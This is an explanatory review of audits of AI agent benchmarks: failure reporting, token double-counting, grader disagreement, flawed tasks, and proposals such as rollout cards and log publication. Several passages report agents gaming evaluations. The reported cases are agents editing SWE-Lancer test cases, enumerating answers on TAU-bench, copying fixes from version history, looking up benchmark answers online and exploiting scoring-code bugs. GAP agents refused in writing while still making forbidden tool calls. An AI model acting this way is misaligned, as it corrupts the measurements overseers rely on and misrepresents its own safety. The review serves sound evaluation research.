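None of the 50 repositories reports failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. This central finding is easy to check because it refers to specific lines of code, but it is harder to generalize because Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by hand. They say the result isn't an estimate for all agent software. If the sample had been random, a count of zero would have suggested that at most about 6% of all such repositories report their failures. Masters and colleagues also have an interest in finding a problem, since the same paper proposes a format for publishing rollouts as the solution.

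They also applied their selection rules inconsistently. They excluded OpenHands, a popular agent platform, because its evaluation code is in a separate repository, but included SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, which also leave grading to other software, as they note elsewhere in the paper.

The 15 training libraries weaken the headline claim somewhat. Their main product is a trained model, not a benchmark score, so it is less surprising that they don't report a failure count with their scores. For at least four of them (slime, ART, RAGEN and MARTI), the evidence is largely that they discard groups of rollouts with equal or nearly equal rewards. DAPO does this on purpose, because groups with equal rewards provide no training signal. The number of discarded groups is useful to know, but discarding a group isn't a failure in the same sense as a crashed container.

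Some of the grades are also debatable, such as the 3 for SWE-bench, which rests partly on the disputed claim about empty patches. The paper's summary says the 31 repositories with a grade of 2 "drop failures with no visible counter". But one of them, the coding tool aider, keeps crashed attempts in the denominator and counts them as failures, which is usually the better rule.

This example also shows that a hidden choice can still produce a reasonable score. How much the choice matters depends on how often runs fail for technical reasons, which readers can't learn from the code. If an agent scores *s* when technical failures count against it, and a share *f* of its attempts fail this way, leaving them out raises the score to *s*/(1 − *f*). A score of 50% rises by half a point if technical failures are 1% of attempts, and by 5.6 points if they are 10%. Readers could judge the effect from a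 published failure count.

Reporting failures is feasible. By default, the evaluation library Inspect AI raises an error when a sample fails, so failures stay hidden only if the user turns this setting off. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which is outside the audited sample, also checks its results against a list of all 1,080 planned episodes and distinguishes between agents that failed, runs that the infrastructure ended and episodes that never started. An agent that uses up its budget counts as a failure. If an episode still has no score after a rerun, the benchmark reports two results, one counting the episode as a failure and the other as a success. No episode was missing from the published data, so the two results were identical.

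### The 37 discrepancies

Masters and colleagues also list 37 cases in which two tools or reports give different values for what looks like the same thing. Of these, 22 concern task success, 9 costs or token counts, and 6 timing. They describe the cases as differences for "fixed evidence", but by their own classification most are looser comparisons.

| What the two values have in common | Cases |
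|---|---|
| The same output, request or rollout | 5 |
| The same model and tasks, but separate runs or reports | 13 |
| Only the name of the measure | 12 |
| The same project, but different settings, scripts or leaderboards | 7 |

Only the five cases in the first row are supposed to isolate the reporting rule. Four of them concern tokens or costs. The fifth is the 15.6-point gap between SWE-agent and Agentless on SWE-bench Verified, but those two scaffolds submitted different patches. So none of the 22 task-success cases scores the same output in two ways.

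Seven more cases come from SWE-bench leaderboards, with gaps of 3.4 to 19.6 points. In the only one that names both systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score differs by 4 points between Anthropic's tools and OpenHands. A better scaffold solves more tasks, so this gap doesn't show that anyone scored the agents differently. The same objection applies to the training times of TRL and OpenRLHF. The list even includes Inspect AI's separate timers for working and waiting, although the tool makes clear what each one measures.

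The list also contains errors. It gives a gap of 10.5 points between two MMLU scripts for Falcon-40B, but the scores Hugging Face published for those scripts, 55.8% and 52.7%, are 3.1 points apart. It also uses Mixtral's 24.6-point gap on ARC for three rows.

Cases where one name covers two measures are more convincing. "MATH" can mean the full test set or a selection of 500 problems, and reports on Llama-3.1-70B used both. Meta also uses two kinds of average in its documents for this model. Suppose a model answers 50% of 900 law questions correctly and 90% of 100 physics questions. Pooling all the questions gives 54%, while averaging the two subjects gives 70%. Both are legitimate, but a reader who sees only "accuracy" can't tell which was used.

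### Tokens counted twice

Token counts are the clearest examples in the list, because two programs can count the same request. They matter because providers charge by the token, and many comparisons of agents report cost as well as success.

An agent usually resends its whole conversation to the model at every step. To save work, the provider can cache the processed beginning of the conversation and charge less for reading it. Suppose a request contains 100,000 cached tokens and 5,000 new ones. Anthropic reports 5,000 input tokens and, separately, 100,000 cached tokens. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, reports 105,000 input tokens, including the 100,000 cached ones. Both are correct, but a program that expects Anthropic's format and receives OpenTelemetry's will add 100,000 to 105,000 and get 205,000.

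A user of Langfuse, a tool for tracking model requests, reported an error of this kind, in which one request appeared as 260,421 tokens instead of 130,213. The total almost exactly doubled because nearly the whole request came from the cache. The error came from a program that mixed up two conventions, though Masters and colleagues present it as a disagreement between the conventions.

Other tools miscalculate the price or count repeated requests differently. LiteLLM, which many developers use to connect to models, estimated $0.091 for requests that Anthropic billed at $0.054, an overestimate of 68%. When a request fails and is retried, SWE-agent counts the tokens from every try, while mini-SWE-agent counts only the last one, so SWE-agent's total can be 30% to 100% higher. SWE-agent's method is better for estimating a bill if the provider charges for failed tries, while mini-SWE-agent's is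 closer to what the task would cost if no requests failed. Even without errors, token counts from different companies aren't directly comparable, because their models split text differently. The paper puts this difference at about 10%.

The largest dollar figure in the list is weaker evidence. Aider's three leaderboards, Edit, Refactor and Polyglot, show costs of $0, $8.46 and $14.41 for the same model. These are separate benchmarks, so their costs need not match. The $0 presumably means that nobody recorded the cost.

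### Re-grading MLE-Bench and BrowseComp

The same paper's re-grading experiments provide better evidence on task success because they keep the saved outputs fixed. The largest gap was on MLE-Bench, where the score was 34.2% when success meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning gold. The paper's headline claim that a reporting rule alone can change scores by 20.9 points comes from this gap.

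The calculation is sound, but winning gold is a much stricter standard than beating the median. About 39% of the entries that beat the median also won gold, which reflects how the agents performed and is not a sign of bad measurement. The gap would mislead readers only if a paper reported a "pass rate" without saying what counted as a pass.

BrowseComp, which asks agents to find facts on the web, is a better test of whether graders agree, because all its graders check the same thing, whether an answer matches the reference. Masters and colleagues applied four graders, including fixed rules and judging models, to 5,064 saved answers. The graders disagreed on 274 of them (5.4%), and the highest and lowest scores were 4.17 points apart. In 26 cases, a judging model apparently rejected an answer that matched the reference exactly.

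A gap of 4.17 points is about 211 answers. There were only 274 disagreements, so most of them must have gone in the same direction, with one grader consistently stricter than another. This difference matters most when two papers use different graders.

The gaps from re-grading, including those for SWE-bench Verified and TAU-bench, aren't typical values for published scores. The team could use only benchmarks with saved outputs and at least two existing scoring rules, and the size of each gap depends on the pair of rules compared.

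### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked papers instead of code. They had found two SWE-bench Verified scores for what was nominally the same model, about ten points apart, and after an afternoon of reading they still couldn't tell which one to cite. They then drew up five questions that a reader should be able to answer from a paper and its public repository:

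- Which version of the benchmark, which tasks and which grader did the evaluation use?
- What were the scaffold, tools, stopping rule and container?
- Which model ran, with what settings, and when?
- How many tokens or dollars did it cost?
- How many attempts failed for each kind of reason?

Each answer earned 1 point if the information was present, 0.5 if it was partly present and 0 if it was missing. The average was 0.38 for eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and 0.66 for four that introduced older tests without agents, such as MMLU. Among the agent papers, AgentBench scored highest (0.70), while the original SWE-bench paper and GAIA, a test for general assistants, scored lowest (0.20).

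None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models. None identified its container by digest, a code calculated from the container's exact contents. Several gave only a tag, such as "latest", but a developer can attach the same tag to a new container at any time. Someone who follows the instructions a year later may therefore run the tasks in a different environment without noticing.

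The exact averages deserve less weight, because one person did all the scoring and didn't always apply the same standard. The paper on MBPP, a set of small programming tasks, got full marks for cost because it reported the computing power used in training. The SWE-bench paper reported training time but got zero because it didn't give the cost of running the models. AgentBench got full marks for model settings without naming the software that ran its open models, while SWE-bench lost half a point for the same omission. The scorer judged the OSWorld and MLE-Bench papers only from their abstracts and repositories, because a conversion error made the full text unavailable.

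The question about scaffolds and containers raises the agent papers' average, which would be 0.36 without it, according to Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table. They suggest that the question lowers the average, since it doesn't apply to the older tests. If the cost question is left out too, the agent papers average 0.48 and those on the older tests 0.71. Most of that gap comes from differences in how precisely the papers identify the benchmark version and the tasks.

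The audit covers only papers that introduced a benchmark. Most scores that people compare appear later, in company announcements and on leaderboards, which may disclose more or less than those papers. A low score in the audit doesn't mean that the experiments were bad. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements about the evaluations, only omissions.

### Flawed benchmarks and tasks

A fully documented benchmark can still give wrong results if its tasks or graders are faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, separates two conditions for a meaningful score. Task validity means an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means the grader reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded. According to Zhu, the do-nothing agent on TAU-bench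 violates task validity because it succeeds without any skill. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% of OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. A wrong patch that passes the tests on SWE-bench violates outcome validity.

The checklist has one part for each of these conditions and a third for reporting, which covers whether developers disclose the problems they couldn't fix. The team applied it to popular agent benchmarks. According to Zhu's summary, more than half had implementation flaws, more than half didn't address the limits of their grading methods, and 80% didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design and implementation. For example, the team found that agents could modify test cases on the coding benchmark SWE-Lancer and could pass TAU-bench tasks by listing every possible answer.

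These percentages describe benchmarks that the team picked for their popularity. They don't show how many tasks are affected, because a benchmark with one flaw counts as flawed, whether the flaw affects one task or all of them.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. AI companies had used some of these benchmarks to present recent models, and the others came from NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each task, the agent read the instructions, environment and grading code, and looked for problems such as a missing requirement or a wrong reference answer. It reported a major problem, meaning one that should make the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks and only minor problems in another 15.1%.

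The rate varied widely by subject. It was 13.2% for mathematics, 14.1% for coding, 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks, and 42.2% for safety benchmarks, which often need complicated grading. Many of the 168 benchmarks consist of ordinary questions, so the 25.7% isn't specific to agent evaluations.

The rate also counts reported faults that may not be real. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the same shares applied to all flagged tasks, 19% to 23% of tasks would have a real major problem. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and comes from 12 prominent benchmarks, and because a task with several findings can be faulty even if one of them is wrong.

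The auditor also misses problems. A version that could also read saved rollouts found 14 of the 21 specific faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had independently repaired. On average, the version without rollouts flagged a major problem in only 53% of the tasks where the version with rollouts flagged one. Wang and colleagues call this overlap substantial, but it means that almost half of those findings depend on what evidence the auditor is given.

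Without the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These gains are hard to interpret because removing any group of hard tasks raises the average. Wang and colleagues tested whether their auditor simply flags tasks that agents fail and concluded that it doesn't. Still, when Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired 28 tasks instead of removing them, the average rose by only about 4.2 points.

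### Successes recorded as failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked each of 150 rollouts that benchmarks had recorded as failures to see whether the agent had really failed. Of these rollouts, 57 came from OSWorld and 23 or 24 came from each of four web benchmarks (WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench).

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, first reviewed all 150 rollouts, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, plus 30 on which they had agreed. The final result was:

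| Judgment | Rollouts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent really failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| The agent succeeded, but the grader rejected its work | 16 | 10.7% |
| The task was broken | 7 | 4.7% |
| Unclear | 5 | 3.3% |

The paper's main figure of 15.3% wrong verdicts (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) combines the rejected successes with the broken tasks. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations and got no credit. In an OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The agent didn't complete that task, but the failure doesn't measure its ability.

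If 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures were really successes, a recorded success rate of 40% would rise to 46.4%, and one of 80% would rise to about 82%. The true correction could be smaller or even negative, because Dong and colleagues didn't check the recorded successes, some of which may also be wrong.

The rate of wrong verdicts also depends on the benchmark and the reviewer. It was 21.7% on WebArena and zero on WorkArena, but WorkArena had only 24 rollouts, so its true rate could still be above 10%. On the 104 rollouts that everyone reviewed, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one group of people each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other group judged 20.2% wrong. These were mostly difficult cases, so reviewers would probably agree more on an ordinary sample.

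Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. An audit of text-only rollouts would therefore probably miss many grading errors of this kind.

### Scores as ranges

Sometimes the saved records are too incomplete to settle whether an agent succeeded. Gao and Zhou (2026) audited this directly in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, which Chen summarizes. They used a fixed checklist to sort completed rollouts into three groups: those whose records support a success, those whose records support a failure, and those whose records can't settle the question. With *P* supported successes and *U* unsettled cases among *N* rollouts, they report a range instead of a single score:

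from *P*/*N* to (*P* + *U*)/*N*

If the records support 60 successes and 25 failures out of 100, the score is between 60% and 75%. *AGIBenchmark* uses the same idea for episodes it can't score.

Gao and Zhou applied the method to five public benchmarks. One was the online-shop part of τ³-bench, a later member of the TAU-bench family, where they examined 300 completed rollouts. Only one rollout lacked evidence of the final state, which alone would widen the range by a third of a point. More seriously, the recorded reward did not match the recorded actions in 24 rollouts (8%). If all 24 rewards were wrong in the same direction, the score would be off by 8 points. But a mismatch doesn't show whether the reward or the record of the actions is wrong.

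A benchmark can do well in this audit and still have an unreliable grader because, as Chen points out, checking the evidence behind a score doesn't test whether the grading code works.

### The audits side by side

Averaging the results of these audits makes no sense, because repositories, tasks and recorded failures are different units. The audits also are not independent samples, since several cover the same popular benchmarks, such as WebArena and OSWorld.

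| Audit | Sample | Main result | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters and colleagues | 50 hand-picked repositories | None reports failed runs beside the score | Repositories |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 12 papers that introduced benchmarks | 0.38 for agent benchmarks, 0.66 for older tests | Average disclosure score from 0 to 1, by one rater |
| Zhu (Agentic Benchmark Checklist) | A set of popular agent benchmarks | More than half have implementation flaws | Benchmarks |
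| Wang and colleagues | 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks | 25.7% have a major problem, according to an AI auditor | Tasks |
| Dong and colleagues | 150 recorded failures on five computer-use benchmarks | 15.3% are wrong verdicts, including 4.7% from broken tasks | Recorded failures |
| Gao and Zhou | 300 completed rollouts from τ³-bench's online shop, one of five benchmarks | In 8%, the reward and the actions disagree | Completed rollouts |

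## Proposals for publishing the evidence behind a score

An evaluator can narrow a range like Gao and Zhou's by saving more evidence. Several proposals from 2026 set out what evaluators should save and publish. Their requirements range from a complete record of every attempt to one extra number beside the score.

### Rollout cards

The rollout card is a format for publishing an agent's runs together with the rules used to score them. Masters and colleagues based it on datasheets and model cards, the standard documents for describing datasets and trained models.

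The core of the card is the rollout record, which contains the task, the state of the environment, every message, model output, tool call and tool result, the timings, and the files the agent produced. If several agents worked together, the record also shows which agent did what. The software has to store a crash or cancellation as a change in the run's status, so failed runs stay in the record. Readers must be able to open the record without the software that produced it.

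The second part, a list of reporting rules, gives the parts of the record used to calculate each published score and the procedure applied to them, with the code, settings or version where available.

Each rule comes with a list of what it leaves out, called a drops manifest. This list shows which fields and rows the calculation used, which attempts it filtered out and which details it merged. Suppose SWE-agent's developers had published its score on SWE-bench Verified as 25.8%, leaving out the 50 tasks without a patch. The manifest would list those 50 tasks, and a reader could add them back to get 23.2%. If the publisher removed anything for privacy or licensing reasons, the card must also state what is missing and why.

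Masters and colleagues built the format into ERGON, their open-source software for reinforcement learning. ERGON logs which fields a scoring script reads, so researchers don't have to fill in this part of the manifest from memory. Those who write their own rules still have to explain some of the consequences themselves. For example, if a score ignores timings, they have to explain that it can't show whether a plan was fast enough to be useful.

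### New questions for old records

Masters and colleagues analyzed four public releases to test whether old records can be used to answer new questions. One was GAP, a benchmark that sends harmful requests to agents with tools. Its data file labels the agent's written reply and its tool calls separately. Of 4,855 replies labeled safe, 1,002 (20.6%) came with forbidden tool calls, which a grader that read only the replies would have missed. In 997 of these cases, the agent refused in writing but still made the forbidden call.

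This is a good argument for saving tool calls, but a weaker example of a finding that the original team missed. The paper that introduced GAP is subtitled "Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety in LLM agents", so GAP's developers evidently knew about the problem. The 20.6% also applies to deliberately harmful requests, not ordinary use.

The other three analyses vary in strength:

- In MAESTRO, which tests teams of agents on software tasks, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run 11,586. Masters and colleagues suspect that coordination wastes effort. But harder tasks would produce the same pattern, since they take more work and fail more often.
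- In 908 attempts to prove mathematical theorems, all 44 that took one step succeeded, compared with 74 of the 864 longer ones (8.6%). Masters and colleagues themselves say that this doesn't show that longer searches cause failure.
- A crossword-solving program scored 0.44 on average when it abandoned unpromising branches and 0.32 when it didn't, although it tried far fewer distinct moves. This comparison is more convincing because both versions attempted the same 20 puzzles.

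Masters and colleagues picked these four releases from a wider search. Most of the public releases they looked at contained only final outputs, which would not have been enough for such analyses.

Saved records also let researchers check individual successes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did this for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They reran the grader on the saved output, checked whether the agent had really computed its answer, looked for false claims in its final message, and ran each task five times to see whether the result was stable. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes met them, and the others failed mainly because their results were unstable.

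The other passes may still have been correct. For example, a pass fails the first check if the grader can't run offline. The stability check is strict, because an agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of solving it five times in a row.

### Liu's cheaper checks

Producing a full rollout card takes some work. Liu proposes smaller changes, most of which need only a few lines of code:

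- Leaderboards should show the share of attempts that reached the grader. The Generalist's entry on HAL would then have read "accuracy 30%, graded 51%".
- Harnesses should count each model request once. They should also print the ratio between all logged usage and usage without duplicates, since a ratio of exactly 2 is an obvious sign of double counting. Across 133 of HAL's runs, the reported costs were 36.5% too high in total.
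- Each recorded action should carry a label that shows whether it came from the agent, the simulated customer or the grader. The grader should run the reference solution in a separate environment or at least write to a separate list.
- Every score should name the version of the grader and the task data. When a leaderboard changes its grader, it should publish the scores from before and after. A re-grading program should stop if too many of the replayed tool calls return something different from the original run.
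- Archives should include a file that lists the known errors, the affected records and how to correct them.

Liu designed these checks around errors that had already happened, so it is unclear how many other errors they would catch. Reporting the share of graded attempts would not have exposed the fault in Chen's TAU-bench experiment, where the harness graded every episode, but often wrongly. Running the reference solution in a separate environment would have prevented that fault. None of the checks would reveal a badly written test on SWE-bench.

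τ²-bench already follows part of this advice. Besides publishing both sets of banking scores, it has shown old and new results on separate tabs since version 2.0.0, with a warning not to compare them.

### Harbor

Shared software can reduce the number of places where such errors arise. Without it, someone has to connect every agent to every benchmark separately, which takes 1,760 connections for 22 agents and 80 benchmarks. Harbor, which began as the software for Terminal-Bench, defines a common format for tasks, so each agent and each benchmark needs only one connection, or 102 in total.

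Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe converting more than 80 benchmarks to this format. A conversion can easily change the scores, so they ran what they call parity experiments. They ran the same agent, model and settings several times on both the original benchmark and the converted one, then compared the average scores. An automated reviewer, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer also checked each conversion.

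Equal averages are good evidence that a conversion hasn't changed the benchmark much overall. They don't show that the benchmark is sound, since both versions may contain the same faulty tests. A conversion can also break a few tasks without changing the average by more than the noise. Breaking 4 tasks out of 400, for example, would lower the score by at most 1 percentage point.

Shi and colleagues later audited tasks while looking for difficult ones to include in a new, smaller benchmark, and reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human review, the converted version never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. In a SWE-bench Pro task, the tests required exact log messages and labels that the instructions didn't mention. CRustBench, where agents translate C programs to Rust, rejected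 correct translations that didn't match a particular handwritten interface.

The team also ran eight models on 54 of the benchmarks, at a cost of more than $300,000, and released the roughly 300,000 rollouts, so others can re-grade them.

### Hugging Face's guide

On November 23, 2026, Hugging Face published *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide for people who build their own evaluations. Ghosh argues that private methods, code and data make evaluations harder for others to check or build on. In the guide's main example, as described in PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), an agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a Raman spectrum, which shows how a material scatters light. The ratio between two peaks indicates how many defects a sample of graphene has.

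Before they tested any models, the guide's developers wrote a script that skipped the fitting and just read the height of each peak. The script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, and a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so they added a check of the fitted values for each peak.

The saved runs were as useful as this test. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times, but 11 of those attempts left no results file and only two produced a bad fit. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was bad at fitting curves. The example uses eight artificial spectra with three attempts each, so it demonstrates a procedure but is weak evidence of how good the model is.

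### The case for reading run logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) go further in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, arguing that evaluators have to study the logs before anyone can trust a score. An agent may pass by taking a shortcut, such as copying the fix from a project's version history, or fail because a tool was missing. Even a correct score may not predict how useful the agent is elsewhere, and it can hide dangerous actions the agent took to reach a correct result.

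They demonstrated their approach on TAU-bench's airline tasks with 13 models. Two language models searched the logs for faulty grading, and people checked their findings. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. When they excluded these tasks, the average chance of solving a task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

For the average to double like this, the excluded tasks must have averaged only about 1.6%. Nearly impossible tasks would be expected to score that low, but the team had started its search with tasks that agents almost never solved. The case for excluding them therefore depends on the manual checks, not on the rise in the score.

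The logs also show that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two models scored about equally well on the remaining tasks. An airline would want to know about this difference, although the comparison covers only 13 tasks.

One of the three objections to log analysis that Kirgis and colleagues discuss is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Another objection is that only the outcome matters, but a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do in other settings. An agent that copied a fix from the version history can't do that with a new bug, which has no fix to copy.

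The third objection, that language models are unreliable readers of logs, is harder to dismiss. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognizing a behavior in a log is much easier than completing the task. In a study by Shi and colleagues, two people sorted 200 failed rollouts by cause, and their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with the final human labels was 0.51. That agreement is probably high enough for rough counts of common failures, but too low to rely on for a single rollout.

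Kirgis and colleagues want logs to be released by default for new models, benchmarks and large leaderboards, with restricted access where necessary. Applied strictly, this would mean that a leaderboard could list a score only if outsiders, or at least approved evaluators, could inspect the runs behind it. Some members of the team work for organizations that make log-analysis tools, so they have an interest in the proposal being adopted.

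### Cost, privacy and leaked answers

Storing the text of agent logs is cheap compared with producing it. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on HAL's rollouts, whose logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Screenshots and copies of containers can take up far more space.

Labor is a more serious obstacle, since someone has to document the logs and remove sensitive material. But checking the logs can be quick. Liu found the errors in HAL and τ²-bench within a few days, without running an agent.

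Hugging Face's *Agent Traces*, a guide to publishing logs on its site, warns that logs can contain passwords, private code and personal data. This matters more when agents work on a company's real files than when a benchmark uses invented customers. Publishers can remove such data or restrict access to the logs, and a rollout card would show what they had removed.

Published logs can also give away test answers. When Kapoor and colleagues inspected HAL's logs, they found agents that searched Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task. HAL encrypts its archives, but a script on its website contains the passphrase. The encryption probably keeps the answers out of automatically collected training data, but anyone who wants them can still decrypt the archives.

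The Hugging Face guide recommends protecting the test questions while publishing the harness, the grading method and the reasons behind the task design. This is a reasonable compromise, but it prevents outsiders from noticing when a test doesn't match its instructions, as in the SWE-bench Pro task, though approved reviewers could still check for this. PyTorchKR also mentions a trial by Google DeepMind in which a secure computing environment hid the test questions from the model's developer and the model from the evaluator.

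### Companies' incentives

AI companies may refuse to release logs because the logs could reveal trade secrets. Kirgis and colleagues again suggest restricted access for independent evaluators. This helps only if the company can't choose lenient evaluators. Outside checks are rare now. According to research cited in the Hugging Face guide, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one source.

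Disclosure also doesn't stop a company from choosing the rule that makes its results look best, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge. If a company reports how often its agent beats the median competitor on MLE-Bench, readers with the saved entries can still work out how often it won gold. But they can't check runs that the company doesn't publish. A company could run a benchmark ten times and publish a complete, accurate rollout card for only the best run. To prevent this, it would have to commit to a list of planned runs in advance and account for all of them afterward.

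### Adoption by late 2026

Several major leaderboards, including HAL, SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, now publish logs. Hugging Face's site can display logs from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi without conversion. In late November, *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) described a test of six open models on a difficult engineering benchmark from Google. The whole test, from containers to logs, used Hugging Face's infrastructure.

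Rollout cards are at an earlier stage. Masters and colleagues have published 21 examples, 17 of which contain the runs themselves. The examples show that the format can handle many kinds of benchmark, but not that other researchers want to use it, because Masters and colleagues made all 21.

The evidence that published logs change practice comes mainly from individual cases. HAL's team, for example, withdrew one scaffold's results but only added warnings to the scores that Liu had questioned. Formally requiring logs might not achieve much more by itself, because most kinds of reporting improved no faster after conferences introduced checklists.

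Public bodies have mostly offered advice, such as the International Network's recommendation to keep full logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a more detailed guide led by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, advises evaluators to define the purpose of the analysis first. It uses 40 hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark to show how logs can reveal whether an evaluation worked as intended. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has reported cases of cheating, which Kirgis and colleagues cite. Some agents found the answers to hacking tasks in online blogs, and others exploited errors in the scoring code.
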